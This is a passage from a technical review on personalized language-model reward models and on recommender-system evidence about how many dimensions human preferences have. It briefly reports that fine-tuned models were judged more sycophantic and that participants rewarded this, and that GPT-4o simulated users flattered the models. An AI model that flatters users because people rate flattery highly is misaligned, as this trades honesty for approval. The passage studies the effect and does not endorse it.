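The pooled model had no information about individuals, yet it achieved three-quarters of the personalized model's improvement over the base model in ratings and nearly all of it in rankings. Without the pooled model in the trial, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from personalization. Participants even thought the pooled model knew their preferences better than the base model did, and they gave the lowest score on this question to the model that had received a description of them. People's feeling that a response suits them personally is therefore weak evidence that it does.

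When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the personalized model beat the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%). It had a small advantage on some other measures. Participants rated it 1.46 points higher (p = 0.035). Its lead in first choices (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests) and the extra ten cents a week that participants said they would pay for it (p = 0.052) were just short of statistical significance.

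The difference in ratings depends on how the analysis treats technical failures, which affected the pooled model more often. The difference is 1.46 points after a statistical adjustment for the failures. If every trial in which any model failed is dropped, the difference is about 0.7 points in the published estimates, well within the margin of error, but the lead in first choices hardly changes.

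Even if the difference between the two models is real, it may not come from individual tastes, because the models were also trained differently. The personalized model learned a generic set of user vectors alongside the personal ones, and half of its training objective used the generic set. The trial didn't test this model with the generic vectors in place of the personal ones. That test would have shown what the personal vectors add, much like deleting the personal terms in Reward Basis Decomposition.

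Both fine-tuned models largely learned a style that people generally like. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. A language model that graded the conversations also scored the fine-tuned models as more specific, more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to all three traits, even after adjustment for length. The personalized model kept a significant advantage over the base model after adjustment for length, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The researchers think this suggests that the personal vectors capture more than a taste for long answers.

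The gap between the two models could be small even if people want different things. PRISM contains few choices per participant, so the personal weights may be inaccurate. The researchers also point out that the pooled model could have learned what people who ask about a topic tend to like, which would have made it easy to serve participants who returned to their old topics. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the description of an ideal assistant they had written in the original study still represented their preferences.

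### How closely simulated users match people

The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o simulating each participant. It received the participant's demographic details, values and description of an ideal assistant, much as in Shenfeld and colleagues' relabelling of PRISM. The simulated user ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

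The simulated users predicted the average well. The overall strengths of the four models correlated with the human results at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. The simulated users predicted individuals much less accurately. The table includes Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order as the participant ranked them, minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

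| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Favourite correct | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings in the same trial | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Simulated user, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The population's average order, for everyone | about 32% | about 0.18 |
| Random order | 25% | 0 |

The row for the average order is an estimate from the published results for the whole population. Comparing the simulated users with it shows that little of their success came from knowing the individual. Simulated users that held their own conversations did no better than giving the average order for everyone, and by Kendall's τ they did worse. Those that read the real conversations did slightly better than the average order, but the participants' replies may have revealed which model they were enjoying.

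Part of the problem was that simulated users strongly preferred whichever model came first. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, whereas people chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this bias in their data by showing GPT-4o every pair in both orders.

The simulated users' writing also varied less than people's. They favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only people raised subjects such as abortion. The simulated users repeated phrases from their profiles, flattered the models and wrote in polished prose. They differed least from one another when discussing emotional wellbeing, the subject on which people differed most.

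These findings weaken the case for six dimensions more than the high correlations might suggest. The number of dimensions depends on how each person's preferences deviate from the average, and a simulation can get those deviations wrong even when it reproduces the average almost perfectly. Six could be too low or too high. It is too low if simulated users are more uniform than people in their preferences as well as in their writing. But GPT-4o may also wrongly infer people's tastes from their age, religion or nationality, which would add dimensions that no human population shares.

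## What recommender systems suggest about the rank of human preferences

Unlike preference datasets for language models, recommender systems have hundreds of millions of judgements by real people, many of them about the same items. Low-rank models predict these judgements well, and Bose and colleagues took their low-rank assumption from this field. But the number of useful dimensions depends on what people are judging. For films, the first few dimensions improve predictions a great deal, and hundreds more each help a little. For Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, two dimensions do almost as well as three.

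### Factoring a table of ratings

The standard method is *matrix factorization*. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating of item j by person i as

r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bⱼ + bᵢ + pᵢ · qⱼ.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bⱼ is how much higher than average people rate item j, and bᵢ is how much higher than average person i rates items. The vectors pᵢ and qⱼ hold k numbers each, called factors. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe rates items 0.3 lower than average. Without factors, the prediction for Joe is 3.9 stars. If Joe has a weight of −0.6 on romance and *Titanic* scores 1 on romance, the prediction drops to 3.3.

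In reward terms, μ + bⱼ is the shared direction, pᵢ holds the user weights and pᵢ · qⱼ is the individual deviation, so the number of factors limits the rank of the deviations. Joe's harshness, bᵢ, would cancel out if he compared two films, so a model with no factors corresponds to one shared reward function.

Unlike the reward models, the method fits a film's factors to its ratings as free parameters instead of computing them from the film's content.

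### Accuracy and the number of factors

In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 customers. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings 10% better than its own system, Cinematch. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell report how the error of plain matrix factorization depends on the number of factors. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings, in stars.

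| Factors | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.9799 | 0.9140 | 0.9074 | 0.9046 | 0.9025 | 0.9009 |

Ten factors lower the squared error by 13% and 200 factors lower it by 15.5%, so the first ten account for 84% of the improvement. The error keeps falling as factors are added. Koren and colleagues also chart more elaborate models with up to 1,500 factors, and these too become more accurate with more factors.

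These figures give a rough spectrum. Each of the first ten factors lowers the squared error by 0.0125 on average, each of the next ten by 0.0012 and each of the last hundred by 0.00003. This is close to the spectrum of the 1/j² population described earlier, in which a rank-5 model missed only a tenth of the differences between people. The true spectrum probably falls more slowly, because the error added by estimating each extra factor hides part of what the later factors contribute.

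### Gains that have nothing to do with taste

Netflix's data also show how much a model can improve without learning anything about individual taste. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, let films' popularity and people's generosity change over time, and let people differ in how much of the rating scale they use. This lowered the error from 0.9799 to 0.9555, almost as low as Cinematch's 0.9514. Adding the number of films a person rated on the same day lowered it to 0.9278. Together, these changes reduced the error by 0.052 stars, compared with 0.066 for the first ten factors.

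Koren's explanation for the last step is that people who rate many films in one day are mostly rating films they saw long ago. Some films come to mind mainly for people who loved them, and others mainly for people who hated them, so ratings from such days are skewed. Most of the gain from this step disappeared once the model also had factors, which suggests that the factors already captured some of the same pattern. That pattern reflects which films people remember to rate as well as which they would enjoy.

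Time has a similar effect. A ten-factor model that tracks changes over time and accounts for which films each person rated has an error of 0.8971, lower than that of plain factorization with 200 factors. An analyst who saw only the error curve for plain factorization could mistake some of these effects for extra dimensions of taste.

The way researchers fit a model can matter more than either. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran old methods on MovieLens 10M, a set of 10 million film ratings by about 72,000 people. Plain factorization had an error of 0.7756 with 64 factors and 0.7720 with 512. Fitting the 512-factor model with a Bayesian method lowered the error to 0.7633, an improvement more than twice as large as the one from adding 448 factors. Earlier papers had reported errors of 0.803 and 0.826 for essentially the same plain model, so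 careless fitting had raised the error at least eight times as much as cutting the factors from 512 to 64 did.

### From ratings to comparisons

Matrix factorization also works with comparisons. In *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Lu and Negahban (2014) assume a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each item, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to score differences. They fit the table by maximum likelihood and penalize the sum of its singular values, as Negahban and Wainwright do. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a person's scores, so Lu and Negahban require each row to sum to zero.

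If the table has rank r, the squared error is at most on the order of r·d·log(d)/n, where n is the total number of comparisons and d is the average of the number of people and the number of items. This matches the rate for numerical ratings. With 250 people, 250 items and rank 4, r·d·log(d) is about 5,500 comparisons, or 22 per person. Lu and Negahban confirmed the rate on simulated tables of exactly rank 4, so their experiments give no evidence about people.

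In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested a similar model on real ratings and compared it with a single ranking for everyone. They turned the ratings into comparisons, so a person who gave one film four stars and another two counted as preferring the first. The table shows how well each method ordered films whose ratings were left out of training. The measure, NDCG@10, reaches 1 if each person's ten highest-rated films come first in the right order.

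| | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 10M | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *20 ratings per person* | | | |
| One ranking for everyone | 0.750 | 0.726 | 0.761 |
| Personal rankings | 0.731 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| *100 ratings per person* | | | |
| One ranking for everyone | 0.748 | 0.710 | 0.766 |
| Personal rankings | 0.790 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| Personal rankings, 100 comparisons only | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.739 |

With 20 ratings per person, the shared ranking did better than the personal rankings on all three datasets, although 20 ratings yield up to 190 comparisons. With 100 ratings, which yield up to 4,950 comparisons, the personal rankings did clearly better. The last row, which is the most relevant to language models, uses only 100 comparisons per person, chosen from those with the largest gaps in stars. There, the personal rankings lost most of their advantage, and on Netflix the shared ranking did better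 again.

People's tastes in films therefore differ enough for personal rankings to help, but a low-rank model can still do worse than a shared one when there is little data on each person. Limited data could also explain the null results on PRISM and Community Alignment. The experiment doesn't show how many dimensions the differences have, because the published comparison doesn't vary the rank.

### Low rank in parts of the table

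Suppose people's preferences among comedies depend only on their taste for slapstick, their preferences among horror films only on their tolerance for gore, and so on for 20 genres, and that these tastes are unrelated. People's preferences then vary along one dimension within each genre but along 20 across the whole catalogue.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Local Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, built a model for tables like this. It fits separate low-rank matrices around different points in the table, giving more weight to ratings of similar items by similar people, then combines the matrices in a weighted sum. The sum can have a much higher rank than its parts. For example, fifty matrices of rank 10 can add up to a matrix of rank 500.

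Splitting up the table is not necessary for good predictions. The local model, which does so, predicted ratings better than classical methods did, and this looked like evidence against a small global rank. However, its reported error on MovieLens 10M was 0.7815, while a well-tuned global model with 64 factors reached 0.7756 in tests by Rendle and colleagues. The local model might also have improved with better tuning. The comparison does not support a rank of five or ten either, since the global model used 64 factors and did slightly better with 512.

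### What too few dimensions leave out

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, found that even larger models can help when the task is to pick items from a large catalogue. They fitted models with 64 to 4,096 dimensions to records of what people had liked or listened to. Recommendation quality stopped improving at about 1,024 dimensions on MovieLens 20M, but kept improving beyond that on the Million Song Dataset, which has 41,140 songs.

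These numbers don't measure how many tastes people have. The model has no separate term for popularity, so some of its dimensions must represent it. Listening records also depend on what people have come across, and two songs may appear together only because they are on the same album.

Models with few dimensions recommended mostly popular items. Two models with almost the same accuracy could differ greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) reports a related result for MovieLens 10M, where smaller models made more of the 10,681 films unreachable for users.

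Ohsaka and Togashi explain this by counting the rankings a model can produce. A model with one dimension and no popularity term can produce only two, one ranking and its reverse. With two dimensions and four items, it can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In general, a model with d dimensions can produce at most n²ᵈ rankings of n items, so it cannot match the preferences of someone whose ranking is not among them.

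The problem can grow over time. In a simulation, Ohsaka and Togashi trained a model on half of each person's record, recommended 50 items, added the ones the person had liked in the full record, and trained again. On MovieLens, 64 dimensions worked better than 128 or 256 in the first round but worse in later ones, because the smaller model's recommendations kept adding data about the same items. RLHF could have a similar loop if developers collect new comparisons of responses written by a personalized model. Tastes missing from the reward model would then rarely show up in the new data.

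### Low rank without a few underlying tastes

Koren and colleagues could interpret the main factors in the Netflix data. The first separates crude comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads, and the second separates quirky independent films from mainstream ones.

The warning by Udell and Townsend against reading such meaning into low rank rests on a theorem about tables in which each cell is a smooth function f of hidden traits. For a table with m rows and n columns, some matrix of rank at most

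8 · log(m + n + 1) · (1 + 2(Cᵤ + Cᵥ + 1)/ε)²

differs from the table by no more than ε in any cell, where ε is a fraction of the largest value f can take. Cᵤ and Cᵥ are constants that depend on f and the traits.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion to write each cell as the inner product of two very long vectors, one for the row and one for the column. It then uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a linear map can shorten all these vectors while changing their inner products only slightly. The bound on the shortened length grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors and with 1/ε². Increasing the total number of rows and columns from 10,000 to a million raises the bound by only half, but halving ε makes it almost four times as large.

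For a table the size of Netflix's, the bound is too loose to explain why ten factors work so well. Even if both constants were 1 and each cell could be wrong by half the largest possible value, the bound would allow a rank of 17,736 in a table with 17,770 columns.

Udell and Townsend's simulation shows more directly how a good low-rank fit can mislead. They represented each row and column as a random point on a sphere, with 1,000 traits as its coordinates, and set each cell to exp(−distance²), using the distance between its row's point and its column's point. At the looser tolerances, up to 0.03, the rank needed to fit the table grew only about logarithmically with its size. But two random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly always about the same distance apart, so almost every cell is close to 0.135, with a typical deviation of only 0.009. A constant table, which has rank 1, already fits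 most cells to within 0.03. Subtracting the constant leaves differences spread almost evenly over 1,000 dimensions.

If these were people's rewards, the shared direction would mask individual deviations of very high rank. The Netflix models avoid this problem by subtracting the averages. Their good fit is still weak evidence about psychology, because the amount of noise in the ratings is unknown. With 200 factors, 84.5% of the squared error left after subtracting the averages remains. Some of it is inconsistency in people's ratings, and some could be taste spread over thousands of small dimensions.

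### Two dimensions in Community Notes

On X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X predicts these ratings with the same formula as for films, but with only one factor. It decides whether to publish a note mainly from bⱼ, which measures how helpful people find the note after the factor has accounted for their viewpoints. A recommender would instead use the factor to show people what suits their viewpoint.

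*Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, used a single factor to avoid overfitting a small dataset, not because of a finding about how people disagree. The median rater had supplied only eight ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X's documentation still gives overfitting as the reason, and X expects to add factors as the data grow.

To test whether one dimension is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 55.7 million public ratings by 531,000 people. The model's error is measured on a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1.

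| Factors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out ratings | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |

Two factors achieve 99% of the reduction in squared error that three do. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, based on the topics at the extremes of each.

They also fitted two factors to scrambled ratings. Each factor accounted for about half of the variance in the notes' fitted positions, as if both were real, but the error on held-out ratings did not fall.

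Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether people's positions carry over to new topics. They learned the positions from eight topics, held them fixed, and predicted ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. The second dimension lowered the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first dimension did. Shuffling people's positions on the second dimension removed the gain. This is good evidence that a few dimensions can describe how real people disagree about new material, though it doesn't establish that the second dimension is trust in institutions.

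Leaving out that dimension loses information about some notes. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divide people politically, X published 71.5% of those most neutral on the second dimension, but 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Adding a second factor would not by itself change these decisions, because the notes also have a low bⱼ in the two-factor model. But it would show that people at one end of the second dimension find them helpful, which the one-factor model cannot represent.

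The small number of dimensions may partly reflect the setting. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research finding that a single dimension fits legislators' votes well when parties are highly polarized, even if the legislators differ on several issues. Community Notes raters answer one question, whether a note is helpful, and the notes are often about politically divisive posts.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

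The average film in the Netflix data has 5,600 ratings, enough to fit a separate set of factors for it. Most responses from a language model are new, and in PRISM only one person judges each new response. Park, Zhang and colleagues show that, without information about the items' content, learning people's preferences takes about r(1 + items/people) comparisons per person, where r is the number of dimensions and logarithms are ignored. For Netflix, this is barely more than r. PRISM has 68,371 responses and 1,500 people, so learning five dimensions would take about 230 comparisons per person.

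Factorization learns a film's features from its ratings, so it needs many ratings of each film. Reward models can score responses that nobody has rated because they rely on features of the text, but they can't represent a taste that those features miss. Factorization doesn't have this limit for films with many ratings, so its success doesn't show that a few functions of a language model's features would work as well.

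The average Netflix customer rated 208 films, which would yield up to 21,528 comparisons, whereas Bose and colleagues had fewer than four comparisons per person from PRISM for fitting. The 200 Community Alignment annotators in Eldagla and colleagues' test had a median of 225 comparisons, which is closer to the 100-comparison row for films, where personal rankings barely beat the shared ranking or lost to it. But the amount of data doesn't determine the rank by itself. The Community Notes test had about 105 ratings per person and showed little structure beyond two dimensions, while Netflix's data, with twice as many ratings per person, supported hundreds of dimensions.

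Which films customers choose to watch and rate reveals something about them. With 200 factors, Koren and Bell lowered the error from 0.9009 to 0.8911 by taking into account which films each person had rated, regardless of the ratings. When annotators are assigned two responses to compare, which responses they saw reveals nothing about them. The advantage of assignment is that differences between annotators' judgments are less likely to reflect what they chose to look at. PRISM falls between these two cases because participants wrote their own prompts.

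**Taste or quality.** Two people can disagree about a film without either being wrong, whereas many differences between responses concern accuracy or whether the response followed the instructions. In the Netflix data, the films' average ratings have a variance of about 0.23, and 200 factors reduce the squared error by 0.15. Predictable differences in taste are therefore roughly two-thirds as large as the differences in films' average ratings. This comparison is approximate because the variance counts every film equally, while the error reduction gives more weight to films with many ratings. On Community Alignment, the individual terms in Eldagla and colleagues' model added nothing measurable to the shared direction. Taste probably matters more for requests for jokes, stories or companionship than for factual questions, so the rank of people's preferences may depend on which prompts a dataset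 contains.
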